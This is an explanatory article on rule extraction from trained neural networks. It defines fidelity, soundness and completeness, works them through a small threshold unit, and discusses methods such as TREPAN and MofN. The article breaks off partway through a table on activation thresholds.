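# Fidelity, soundness and completeness: judging rules extracted from neural networks

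## The network, the rules and the three criteria

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a set of if-then rules that a person can read. A network stores the results of its training as numbers, often millions of them, and a person can't tell from these numbers why two similar inputs lead to different outputs. But a loan officer can question and check a rule such as "if the applicant has no income and has defaulted before, refuse the loan". Work on rule extraction began at the end of the 1980s. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces it to Gallant's connectionist expert systems, in which a simple network served as the knowledge base and a separate routine extracted rules from it to explain its inferences. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*. They found a wave of methods in the 1990s, then a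 decline, then renewed interest as researchers tried to interpret deep networks. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

Rules extracted from a neural network can disagree with it, and three criteria describe how. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. A rule set is sound if the network outputs everything the rules entail, and complete if the rules entail everything the network outputs. Developers of extraction methods have often skipped such tests. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, complained that researchers often describe extracted rules as "approximating" or "explaining" a model without justification, and usually judge the rules by inspecting them.

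### What a trained network computes

A feedforward network is a function from numbers to numbers: the same input always gives the same output. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, sets out the standard definition. The network consists of layers of nodes, or units. Each unit after the input layer multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function σ:

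y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the weights and biases, and they stay fixed afterwards. A network that classifies inputs assigns each one to the class whose output unit has the highest value.

The smallest useful example is a single unit with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 0 or 1. The weights are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the bias is −3. A step activation function makes the output 1 if the weighted sum plus the bias is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The unit therefore outputs 1 exactly when 2a + b + c + d is at least 3. Eight of the sixteen possible inputs, written as four digits in the order a, b, c, d, give output 1: 1001, 1010, 1011, 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 and 0111. That is, the output is 1 when a and at least one other input are 1, or when b, c and d are all 1. A reader can understand a network this small without rules, and can also check every claim about it by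 hand.

### What an extracted rule is

A rule has a body, which states conditions, and a head, which states the conclusion. Wurm writes it as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input x and ψ is a condition on the network's output N(x). The rule holds for the network if every input that meets φ has an output that meets ψ. "If a and b, then 1" holds for the unit above, because a and b together already contribute 3. "If a, then 1" fails, because on input 1000 the sum is only 2. The head describes only what the network outputs, and accuracy separately measures whether that output is right about the world.

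Rules come in several forms. The body of a propositional rule combines yes-or-no conditions on single inputs using "and", "or" and "not", as in "if a and b, then 1". When an input is a number, the condition gives an interval, such as "age between 30 and 40".

An M-of-N rule lists n conditions and fires when at least m of them hold. (Some authors also allow "exactly m" and "at most m".) For the unit, "if at least 3 of a, b, c and d are 1, then 1" holds because any three of the inputs contribute 3 or more. This rule replaces four propositional rules, one for each choice of three inputs, and "at least 5 of 10" replaces 252. The form suits units whose inputs all have equal weight. No single count over the four inputs can reproduce this unit, because a has double weight. For example, 1100 and 0110 contain the same number of ones, but the unit outputs 1 only for 1100. A rule could instead use the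 inequality 2a + b + c + d ≥ 3 as its body. Such a rule, called oblique, would be exactly right but would only restate the weights.

Datalog rules serve a different kind of network, one whose input is a collection of facts about named objects. The rules contain variables, so that one rule covers any number of objects. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, give a medical example:

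diagnose(x, y) ← hasSymptom(x, z) ∧ indicativeOf(z, y)

The head of the rule is on the left. The rule assigns diagnosis y to patient x whenever x has some symptom z that is indicative of y. Suppose Alice has a fever, fever is indicative of both flu and tuberculosis, and Alice has been in contact with Bob, who has a diagnosis of flu. The rule then derives diagnoses of both flu and tuberculosis for Alice. A longer rule from the same paper also requires that x has been in contact with someone who already has diagnosis y, so it derives only the flu diagnosis.

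Datalog applies its rules repeatedly until no new facts appear. If Carol also has a fever and has met only Alice, the longer rule gives Alice her diagnosis in the first round and Carol hers in the second. Networks that work on such data take several steps to turn input facts into predicted facts. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) studies models in which each object becomes a vertex in a graph. The network computes a list of numbers for each vertex, and a scoring function turns the numbers for two vertices into a score. The model predicts a link between the two objects if the score reaches a threshold.

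### Two ways of extracting rules

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) gave the field its usual classification, which groups methods by how much of the network's internal structure they use. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record the outputs and fit rules to these pairs. Decompositional methods examine each unit, write rules for it, and then combine the rules for all the units into rules from input to output.

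On the example unit, a pedagogical method could try all sixteen inputs and fit a decision tree to the outputs. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the input, with a class at the end of each branch. The best first question is whether a is 1, because seven of the eight inputs with a = 1 give output 1, while only one of the eight with a = 0 does. A tree that stops there gives the rule "if a, then 1", which is wrong on two inputs. A tree that continues until every branch contains a single output has four paths to 1: a and b; a and c without b; a and d without b or c; and b, c and d without a. Dropping all the "without" conditions doesn't change the outputs.

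The number of possible input combinations grows too quickly to try them all. Forty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a trillion, so a pedagogical method has to choose its queries and generalise from them. The standard example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik designed to build a decision tree from queries to a network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes the tree as an approximation and reports that it has high fidelity while remaining readable.

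A decompositional method would use the unit's weights to find sufficient conditions, which are groups of inputs that bring the sum to the threshold whatever the remaining inputs are. All four weights are positive, so the remaining inputs can only add to the sum, and the method needs to find only the smallest groups whose weights total 3: a with b, a with c, a with d, and b with c and d. These match the rules from the full tree with its "without" conditions removed, and finding them took no queries. If an input had a negative weight, the search would have to assume that the input is 1 unless the body requires it to be 0. A network with hidden units also requires substitution. For example, "if a and b, then h" for a hidden unit h and "if h, then 1" for the output unit together imply "if a and b, then 1".

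The substitution works cleanly only if h is either on or off. Hidden units in most networks take graded values, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that decompositional methods assume discrete ones. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) dealt with this problem in networks that classify photographs of road scenes using kernels, which are filters that respond to particular visual patterns. They counted a kernel as active when the size of its response exceeded its average over the training images, then fitted trees that relate the active kernels of one layer to those of the next. They report some loss of information, particularly when they chain the approximations of several layers. Their method is decompositional for the layers it covers and treats the rest of the network as a black box. Andrews and colleagues put mixtures of these two approaches in a third category, eclectic.

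The division is still in use. *Bern2Edge* (2026) contrasts TREPAN with two decompositional methods for deeper networks: DeepRED, which works layer by layer, and the more scalable ECLAIRE. But a method's category does not determine how well its rules match the network. Rules extracted after training can match a network exactly. The four rules for the example unit do so, and *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method that breaks a whole network down into a list of rules that always agrees with it. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) says the classic methods have an "irreducible fidelity gap" because they approximate a network after its training, which is too strong as a general claim about extraction after training.

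### Four rule sets for one unit

Extraction from the example unit could produce many different rule sets, depending on the method and on when it stops. Four possible rule sets serve as examples here. Every rule in them concludes 1, and when no rule fires, the output is the default class, 0.

| Rule set | Bodies of the rules | Rules conclude 1, unit outputs 0 | Default gives 0, unit outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
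| A | a | 1000 | 0111 |
| B | a and b | none | 1001, 1010, 1011, 0111 |
| C | a; b and c and d | 1000 | none |
| D | a and b; a and c; a and d; b and c and d | none | none |

Set A is the decision tree that stops after one question. Set C adds a rule for the case without *a*, which corrects one of set A's two errors. Set B contains only one of the rules found by searching the weights, and set D contains all of them.

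### Fidelity, soundness and completeness

The exact definitions use two sets of inputs. R is the set on which the rules conclude 1, and N is the set on which the network outputs 1. For the unit, N contains the eight inputs listed earlier. With two classes and a default of 0, the rules and the network can disagree in only two ways. An input can be in R but not N, and the set of such inputs is written R \ N, or it can be in N but not R, and that set is written N \ R. The last two columns of the table list these inputs for each rule set.

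Fidelity adds up both kinds of disagreement and subtracts them from 1:

fidelity = 1 − P(R \ N) − P(N \ R)

P is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution falls into a given set. In practice, researchers mostly report the percentage of test examples on which the rules and the network agree, as Zhou describes. Fidelity therefore depends on the distribution as well as the rule set, and an input that never occurs in the distribution doesn't affect it.

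Soundness requires every member of R to be in N, or R ⊆ N. A single member of R \ N refutes the claim, however rare that input may be. Only the conclusions of rules count, so the 0 that the default class supplies on the remaining inputs is not a member of R. Tena Cucala and colleagues regard soundness as the minimum requirement for extracted rules, because without it the extent to which the rules explain the model's predictions is unclear. Soundness proofs predate the recent work on Datalog. *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) presented an extraction method and a proof that it is sound.

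Completeness is the reverse inclusion, N ⊆ R, which means that wherever the network outputs 1, some rule also concludes 1. (El Mekkaoui and colleagues use the word for input coverage, the share of inputs on which at least one rule fires.) Neither inclusion is very useful alone, because a rule set with no rules is trivially sound, and a single rule with an empty body, which fires on every input, is trivially complete. When both inclusions hold, R and N are the same set, and the rule set is faithful.

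The definitions carry over to Datalog with little change. The input becomes a whole dataset D, and the output becomes a set of derived facts. Wang and colleagues write T_R(D) for the facts that one round of the rules derives from D, and T_M(D) for the facts that the model M predicts from it. The rules are sound if T_R(D) ⊆ T_M(D) for every dataset D, and complete if T_M(D) ⊆ T_R(D) for every D. In their medical example, the model predicts flu for Alice but not tuberculosis. The short rule derives both, so it is unsound. A rule set that failed to derive the flu would be incomplete, and a doctor who consulted it would find no explanation for the model's prediction. Both properties require a proof, because there are infinitely many possible datasets and nobody can test them all.

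### Accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility

The 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues lists four criteria for the quality of extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. It does not list soundness or completeness. Only fidelity compares the rules with the network they came from.

Accuracy compares the rules with the true labels. Suppose that in the example the correct label is the value of a. Set A is then right on every input, while the unit is wrong on 1000 and 0111, so set A gains accuracy on the same two inputs where it loses fidelity. Zhou based a critique of the whole framework on this conflict. The two measures are easy to confuse. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) compares the accuracy of several networks with that of the rules extracted from them, and treats similar figures as a sign of high fidelity. In one configuration the network reaches 96.3% and the rules 94%,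 so the network errs on 3.7% of the examples and the rules on 6%. If both were tested on the same examples, they disagree on 2.3% of them when their errors overlap as much as possible, and on 9.7% when the errors never overlap. Fidelity could therefore lie anywhere between 90.3% and 97.7%, and only a direct comparison of outputs would give the exact figure. Perfect fidelity, however, does guarantee equal accuracy. The full rule list in *NN2Rules* always agrees with its network, so it has the same accuracy.

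In Zhou's summary, an extraction method is consistent if the rules it produces after different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way. If a second training session gave the example unit a weight of 3 on a and left the other weights and the bias unchanged, a alone would be enough for output 1, and an exact extraction would yield set C instead of set D. Each rule set would match its own network perfectly, but the two would classify the input 1000 differently. Poor consistency may therefore come from the training rather than the extraction.

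Comprehensibility is the hardest of the four to measure. Researchers usually count the rules and the conditions in each. Set A has one rule with one condition, while set D has four rules with nine conditions in total. Shortening a rule list often reduces its agreement with the network. For example, *NN2Rules* also offers a reduced version of its list that is easier to read but has a fidelity below 100%. But counting is crude, because a short rule about obscure quantities can be harder to follow than a long one about familiar things. Townsend and colleagues saw no consensus on how to quantify explainability, and mention studies that instead examine how people respond to the rules.

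## Measuring fidelity: how often rules and network agree

A tester measures fidelity by counting agreements. The procedure is to choose a distribution of inputs, draw n inputs from it, run the rules and the network on each one, and count the k inputs on which the outputs match. The estimate of fidelity is k/n. For a test set X, Zhou gives a version of the earlier formula that also covers more than two classes:

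fidelity = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)), for x in X

where f_R(x) is the output of the rules, including any default class, and f_N(x) is the output of the network. True labels play no part in it, so a tester can use inputs whose correct class nobody knows.

The example unit has sixteen possible inputs, so a tester can try them all. If they are equally likely, fidelity is 14/16 for set A, 12/16 for set B, 15/16 for set C and 16/16 for set D. The figures for A, B and C depend on the distribution of inputs. If a, b, c and d are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.1, input 1000 has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.0729, while 0111 has probability 0.0009. If each is 1 with probability 0.9 instead, the two probabilities are swapped.

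| Rule set | All 16 inputs equally likely | Each input is 1 with probability 0.1 | Each input is 1 with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.5% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| B | 75.0% | 98.2% | 83.8% |
| C | 93.8% | 92.7% | 99.9% |
| D | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Set B has the lowest fidelity when all inputs are equally likely and the second highest when ones are rare, because it disagrees with the network only on inputs that contain at least two ones. Only set D has the same fidelity under every distribution. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without its distribution, and figures from different distributions don't show which of two rule sets is more faithful.

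### Choosing the test inputs

Most researchers measure fidelity on held-out data, examples set aside before training and extraction. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives two reasons for this. The extraction method has not seen these examples, so the estimate is unbiased, and they come from the real distribution, so each kind of disagreement counts in proportion to how often it would occur in practice. But held-out data provide little evidence of how well the rules match the network on combinations of inputs that were rare or absent in the collected data.

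A tester who needs more inputs can generate them from a statistical model of the data, but the results are only as good as that model. Craven's method modelled each feature mainly on its own, which worked badly for diagnosing faults in telephone lines, where many features depend on one another. The trees he extracted using generated inputs had considerably lower fidelity on held-out data than those he extracted from the training examples alone. He generated these inputs for extraction, not testing, but the same model would also have produced a misleading test.

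Uniform sampling gives every possible input the same chance of being chosen. It is useful for testing fidelity across the whole input space, including cases that no dataset contains, but most of the test inputs may be ones that never occur. When Craven used uniform sampling for extraction, fidelity on held-out data fell considerably in three of his six classification tasks, most of all in the telephone task.

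Sometimes the tester can vary the distribution of test inputs. Craven extracted a tree from a network that controlled four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, using data from a period when all the passengers were travelling down. The tree chose the same action as the network in 89.4% of new states with downward traffic, 90.8% with traffic in both directions, and 91.9% when he doubled the upward traffic. So the tree's fidelity did not depend on the traffic pattern used to extract it.

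Controllers raise a further difficulty, because each action affects the next input. If the rules take over from the network, one different action can lead to states the network would never have reached. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, therefore distinguishes fidelity on the states the network encounters from fidelity on the states the rules encounter, and suggests that a tester might also choose states of special interest. He describes an experiment in which decision trees imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees were over 99.9% accurate on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

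Leaving inputs out of a test can also change its distribution. *Bern2Edge* reports that rules extracted from several networks were right on 84.5% to 87.2% of the inputs on which a rule fired. It compares this with the networks' accuracy of 84.3% to 84.6% on all test inputs, and concludes that the rules discriminate at least as well as the networks on the inputs they cover. This doesn't follow, because the covered inputs may be easier, and the networks may also do better on them. Likewise, fidelity measured only on covered inputs is not comparable with fidelity measured on all inputs.

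Even on a well-chosen sample, fidelity is only an average. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, point out that a single test-set figure does not show whether the rules and the network will agree on a particular input. They therefore estimate fidelity separately for each leaf of an extracted tree. They set aside a third of the training data for calibration and compare the tree with the network on it. For a new input they make two estimates, one for each output the network might give, and report the interval between them. The interval is wide where there are few calibration examples. In a tree that predicts whether a drug molecule will block a certain liver enzyme, some leaves had high fidelity and narrow intervals, while the fidelity of others was much less certain. A chemist could rely on the first group of leaves as an account of the network and ignore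 the rest.

Fidelity also gives every disagreement the same weight. In the lift experiment, most disagreements occurred in states where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally. Craven found something similar with a network that predicted exchange rates. The tree agreed with the network only about 80% of the time on whether the rate would rise or fall, but simulated trading on the tree's predictions earned nearly the same profit. He attributes this to the many predictions close to zero, where a tiny difference changes "up" to "down".

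### How much a sample can miss

A rare disagreement may not appear in the sample. Suppose input 1000, the only one on which set C differs from the unit, has probability 0.001. One draw misses it with probability 0.999, and 1,000 independent draws all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. More than a third of such tests would give set C a fidelity of 100%, the same as set D.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the disagreement rate when a test finds no disagreements. If the true rate is p, the probability of no disagreement in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 draws and 0.3% after 1,000. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about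 three million draws without a disagreement.

When the sample contains disagreements, an approximate 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is the measured fidelity and n is the number of examples. For a fidelity of 94% on 300 examples, the margin is about plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. Many published comparisons use test sets of this size or smaller, so a difference of one or two points between two methods may be due to chance.

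Both calculations assume that the draws are independent and that the tester did not use them to choose the rule set. A thousand near-copies of one input provide little more information than a single draw. Craven kept DNA sequences from the same or similar genes together when he divided one of his datasets, so that close relatives of the training sequences could not enter the test set. If a researcher extracts fifty rule sets and reports the one with the highest test fidelity, that figure is likely to be too high. Testing the chosen rule set on a fresh sample would correct it.

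### When one class is rare

High fidelity can also be nearly worthless. Suppose a network has ten yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 only when all ten are 1. A rule set with no rules and a default class of 0 gives the same output on 1,023 of the 1,024 possible inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, its fidelity is 99.9%, even though it misses the only case the network detects.

One remedy is to compare the figure with a majority-class baseline, which is the fidelity of always giving the network's most common output. Here the baseline is also 99.9%, so the rule set adds nothing. For the example unit, which outputs 1 on half of its inputs, the baseline is 50%, so set B's 75% is a real gain. *NN2Rules* includes such a baseline in its graphs, which plot fidelity against the number of rules, starting from no rules and a negative answer for every input, to show how much the rules contribute. The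 first few rules account for most of the fidelity.

Another remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each class that the network outputs. The empty rule set scores 100% where the network outputs 0 and 0% where it outputs 1. The two figures are 100% and 50% for set B, 87.5% and 100% for set C, and both 87.5% for set A. The tester needs enough inputs from each class, and random sampling may not provide them. A thousand uniform draws from the ten-input space miss the all-ones input about 38% of the time, and agreement on the rare class then can't be calculated. It is better to keep sampling until each class has a reasonable number of inputs, and to report these numbers with the percentages.

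The problem occurs in practice. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, started from textbook rules for recognising two types of splice junction, the points in a DNA sequence where the cell cuts out superfluous material. The rules nearly always answered "neither", which was correct for the half of the examples that contained no junction. They therefore classified 61% of all the examples correctly while recognising only 40% of one type of junction and 3% of the other. These figures measure accuracy, but a fidelity score can hide the same failure.

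### TREPAN

The best-known method designed to maximise fidelity is TREPAN. Craven and Shavlik treat extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the network supplies the labels. TREPAN begins by replacing the label of every training example with the network's output, and then grows a decision tree one question at a time. At each step it expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

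where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the estimated agreement between tree and network on those inputs. A node with a reach of 0.4 and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04. It takes priority over a node with a reach of 0.05 and a fidelity of 0.5, which scores 0.025, because an improvement there would affect more inputs.

Ordinary tree-learning programs have few examples near the bottom of the tree, where each node receives only a small part of the data. To make up for this, TREPAN generates inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the node, drawing each feature's value from its distribution in the training data. It then runs the network on these inputs. In the 1995 experiments it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question. The questions can take the M-of-N form, which keeps the tree small. A node becomes a leaf once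 the sample gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there belong to a single class, and the whole tree can have at most 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four datasets. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, to recognise promoters (DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene), to find the regions of DNA that code for proteins, and to predict the party of members of Congress from their votes. They divided the protein data into four parts and each of the other datasets into ten, then tested on each part in turn after training on the rest. In his thesis a year later, Craven allowed trees of up to 31 questions and considered at least 10,000 inputs for each decision.

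| Dataset | Examples | Network accuracy, 1995 | Tree accuracy, 1995 | Fidelity, 1995 | Fidelity, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 96.8% |

The thesis also gives a fidelity of 91.0% for a network that predicts the stress in English words and 89.3% for the telephone task, where Craven extracted the tree from a combination of twenty networks. In all four of the 1995 tasks, the extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. The promoter network and its extracted tree differ in accuracy by only three percentage points, but they disagree on 14.3% of the examples.

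Later methods have often had higher fidelity than TREPAN. *NN2Rules* reports that even its shortened rule lists have higher fidelity than TREPAN's trees on most of its datasets. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) compares three extraction methods, and TREPAN had the lowest fidelity on every dataset. Both comparisons were made by developers of competing methods, and TREPAN's results depend on how large a tree the user allows. In Craven's experiment with word stress, fidelity kept rising as the tree grew.

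The same trade-off appears in *RuleMatrix* (2018), which generates inputs, passes them to the network and extracts a rule list from the results. More generated inputs led to higher fidelity but much longer lists. The paper recommends gradually increasing the number of inputs until fidelity is good or the list exceeds an acceptable length, such as 60 rules. Across different methods, however, a longer rule set does not always have higher fidelity. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two methods on a network that classifies the nodes of a graph. On the Cora dataset, the first method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, and the second reached 78.6% with 318. On the PubMed dataset, the first reached 99.9% with 31 rules, and the second reached 69.7% with 153.

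### Zhou's dilemma

Andrews and colleagues listed both fidelity and accuracy among their criteria, and many developers tried to maximise both. Zhou argued that this is often impossible. When the network is wrong on a test input, the rules lose accuracy if they give the network's output and fidelity if they give the correct one.

The size of the conflict depends on how often the network errs. On an input where the network is right, the rules either match both the network and the label or match neither. With two classes, on an input where the network is wrong, the rules match exactly one of them. If the network's error rate is e, it follows that

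fidelity + accuracy ≤ 2 − e

The sum reaches this limit only if the rules agree with the network wherever the network is right. In the earlier case, the correct label is the value of a, so the unit errs on 1000 and 0111, or 12.5% of the inputs, and the limit is 187.5%. Set A has 87.5% fidelity and 100% accuracy, set C has 93.75% of each, and set D has 100% fidelity and 87.5% accuracy. All three reach the limit, so a gain in one measure means an equal loss in the other. Set B has only 75% of each, and adding the missing rules "if a and c, then 1" and "if a and d, then 1" would raise both. The dilemma therefore does not justify a rule set's errors on inputs the network gets right.

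Zhou's solution was to choose the criteria according to the rules' purpose. Some people want an accurate model that they can read, and use the network only as a step towards it. Zhou called this rule extraction *using* neural networks and proposed to judge it by accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Others want to understand a network that will stay in use. For this purpose, which he called rule extraction *for* neural networks, he proposed to replace accuracy with fidelity. Rules that are more accurate than the network are then undesirable, because they misrepresent how it behaves. Zhou considered the first purpose the principal one.

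Bewley agrees that there is "no coherent halfway point" between the two, and complains that researchers still optimise one measure and evaluate another. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) observes the same confusion in work on models that combine many decision trees, where researchers compare extracted rules by predictive performance and ignore fidelity.

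### Rules that correct their network

Towell and Shavlik's experiments show how poorly extracted rules can reproduce a network's errors. They converted textbook rules about DNA into a network, trained it on examples, and extracted new rules with two methods. SUBSET searches each unit's weights much as described earlier for the example unit. MofN first sorts each unit's weights into groups of similar size and replaces each weight with its group's average. It then removes groups with little influence, retrains the biases, and writes the result as M-of-N rules where possible.

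Their table of results shows that the rules reproduced the network's correct answers far more often than its mistakes. On splice junctions, MofN rules agreed with the network 95% of the time when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. On promoters, the figures were 98% and 10%. These figures come from training examples, on which a trained network makes few mistakes, so the percentages for wrong answers may rest on very few cases. The table also gives the overall agreement on promoters as 99%, which is higher than both the 98% and the 10%. That is impossible if all three rates come from the same pooled cases, so the averaging or the rounding must have differed.

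TREPAN's results allow a similar calculation on held-out data. All four of the 1995 tasks have two classes, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of examples that both get wrong is therefore half of (network error + tree error − disagreement). For promoters this is half of (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3), or about 3.8%. The network was wrong on 9.4% of examples, so the tree repeated about 40% of the network's mistakes.

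| Rules and task | Test inputs | Agreement when network is right | Agreement when network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN, heart disease | held-out | 95% | 90% |
| TREPAN, voting | held-out | 97% | 83% |
| TREPAN, protein coding | held-out | 95% | 58% |
| TREPAN, promoters | held-out | 90% | 40% |
| SUBSET, splice junctions | training | 87% | 38% |
| MofN, splice junctions | training | 95% | 31% |
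| SUBSET, promoters | training | 90% | 24% |
| MofN, promoters | training | 98% | 10% |

The TREPAN rows are calculated from rounded averages and could be off by a point or two. Even so, they show that an extracted tree can copy the network's mistakes, since the heart-disease tree repeated nearly all of them. In every task the tree also made mistakes the network didn't make, on 3% to 9% of the examples, so both fidelity and accuracy could still improve.

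Rules that don't reproduce a network's mistakes can be more accurate than the network. On splice junctions, the MofN rules had a slightly lower error rate than the networks on held-out examples, though the difference was not statistically significant. Towell and Shavlik think the cause is overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples. Extraction removes many small weights, and some of these features disappear with them. In an earlier test on promoters, the rules also beat the networks, but this advantage vanished when the researchers changed the training to reduce overfitting. On all but one of their artificial problems with known answers, the MofN rules recovered the correct concept from fewer examples than the network needed. Retraining the biases may also make the rules more accurate, since it apparently fits them to the true labels rather than to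 the network's outputs.

### When both measures matter

Zhou's proposal is good advice on what to optimise but weaker advice on what to measure. A bank that wants to replace its loan network with rules should choose them for accuracy, as Zhou recommends, since copying the network's mistakes has no benefit. But the bank also has to know which applicants would get a different decision, and why. A list of the cases where the rules and the network disagree gives it this information, and true labels, where the bank has them, show which changes are improvements.

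If the bank keeps the network and wants rules that expose its faults, it needs rules that repeat the network's mistakes. Zhou would drop accuracy as a criterion here, and the accuracy of the rules is indeed irrelevant, but the bank still needs the true labels to identify the mistakes. Overall fidelity is a poor guide to whether the rules repeat them, because mistakes are a small part of any sample. MofN's promoter rules agreed with their networks on 99% of the training examples, yet they would have failed to reproduce about nine in ten of the mistakes. The bank should therefore report fidelity separately for the inputs the network gets wrong.

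A bank that wants one rule set both to describe the network and to replace it must choose, for each network mistake it finds, whether the rules should repeat or correct it. It would do better to keep two rule sets. In the example, set D describes what the unit does, and set A is the better replacement for it.

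## Choosing the logic and background assumptions for a soundness claim

A fidelity test needs only two lists of outputs, one from the rules and one from the network. A soundness claim covers everything the rules entail, including their conclusions on untested inputs. It therefore has no definite meaning until its author states what follows from the rules, which inputs can occur, and what counts as the network asserting a conclusion. Changing any one of these can make a sound rule set unsound, or the reverse, even if the rules and the network stay the same.

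### Which inputs can occur

Sets A and C are unsound for the example unit because of a single input, 1000. Suppose now that a never occurs without b, c or d. For example, a might record that a customer holds a premium account, which the bank gives only to customers with a salary paid in (b), savings (c) or a mortgage (d). The statement "if a, then b or c or d" is then a background theory, and it makes 1000 impossible. If U is the set of inputs that can occur, soundness requires only that

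R ∩ U ⊆ N

Set A concludes 1 on seven of the fifteen remaining inputs, and the unit outputs 1 on all seven, so set A is sound. Set C also becomes sound, and because it was already complete, it is now faithful. Set A remains incomplete because 0111 can still occur.

Making 1000 very rare instead would have raised the fidelity of both sets but left them unsound.

Removing inputs from U can never make a sound rule set unsound, so a strong enough assumption makes any claim of soundness true. If a tester assumes that a is always 0, the only rule in set A never fires, and the set is trivially sound. The assumption therefore needs justification. Some assumptions hold because of how the inputs are encoded. The MONK problems, a standard benchmark, describe each case by six attributes with 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 2 possible values. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* uses a separate yes-or-no input for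 each value, 17 in all. These inputs allow 131,072 patterns, but only 432 of them give each attribute exactly one value. The rest describe impossible cases, such as a jacket of two colours at once, and a rule that fails only on those patterns is still sound for the task.

A different encoding can make the assumption unnecessary. In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler encode the same six attributes in ten yes-or-no inputs, and each of the 1,024 input patterns stands for some combination of values.

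An assumption based only on past data is much weaker. If a combination never appeared in 1,000 independent examples, its true frequency could still be as high as about 0.3%. If the input 1000 does occur, perhaps because a clerk mistyped a record, sets A and C will output 1 where the unit outputs 0, and the soundness proof does not cover that case.

### Truth about the network and truth about the domain

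A rule can be sound for the unit but false about the domain. In the earlier case where the correct label is the value of a, the rule "if b and c and d, then 1" describes the unit correctly, because the unit outputs 1 on 0111, but the correct label there is 0. The rule "if a, then 1" is always correct about the domain but, without the background theory, unsound for the unit. An expert reviewing set D would reject its last rule, but that rule is the most useful one in the set for someone auditing the unit, because it exposes a fault.

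The background theory for a claim about the network therefore shouldn't include expert knowledge about the correct answers. Suppose an expert is certain that every customer with a premium account repays, and the tester adds "if a, then 1" to the background theory. If the input 1000 can occur, set D and this theory together entail 1 for it, but the unit outputs 0. The combination is then unsound, even though set D alone is faithful. Knowledge about which inputs can occur doesn't cause this problem.

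Most of the papers cited here judge rules against the network. Tena Cucala and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Garcez and colleagues use "sound" in this sense, and Wurm uses "hold" the same way. Lehmann and colleagues don't call their rules "sound" and set a stronger requirement, that the rules compute exactly the same function as the network. Towell and Shavlik instead wanted rules that were right about DNA, and their main measure was accuracy. When a paper calls its rules "correct" or "valid", the word may have either meaning, and the quickest way to tell is to check whether the paper compares the rules with the network's outputs or with the true labels.

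### When the network asserts a conclusion

The example unit outputs only 0 or 1, but most networks produce graded values. Suppose a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), replaces the unit's step function, where s is the weighted sum plus the bias, and the weights and bias stay the same. The output is then 0.27 when 2a + b + c + d is 2, 0.50 when it is 3, 0.73 when it is 4 and 0.88 when it is 5. A tester needs a threshold to decide when the output counts as 1. Lehmann and colleagues treat activations above a certain threshold as true and all others as false.

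With a threshold of 0.5, the unit's output counts as 1 on the same eight inputs as before. A threshold of 0.25 adds 1000, 0110, 0101 and 0011. A threshold of 0.7 leaves only 1110, 1101, 1011 and 1111.

| Rule set | Threshold 0.5, all inputs possible | Threshold 0.5, 1000 impossible | Threshold 0.25, all inputs possible | Threshold 0.7, all inputs possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsound | sound | sound | unsound |
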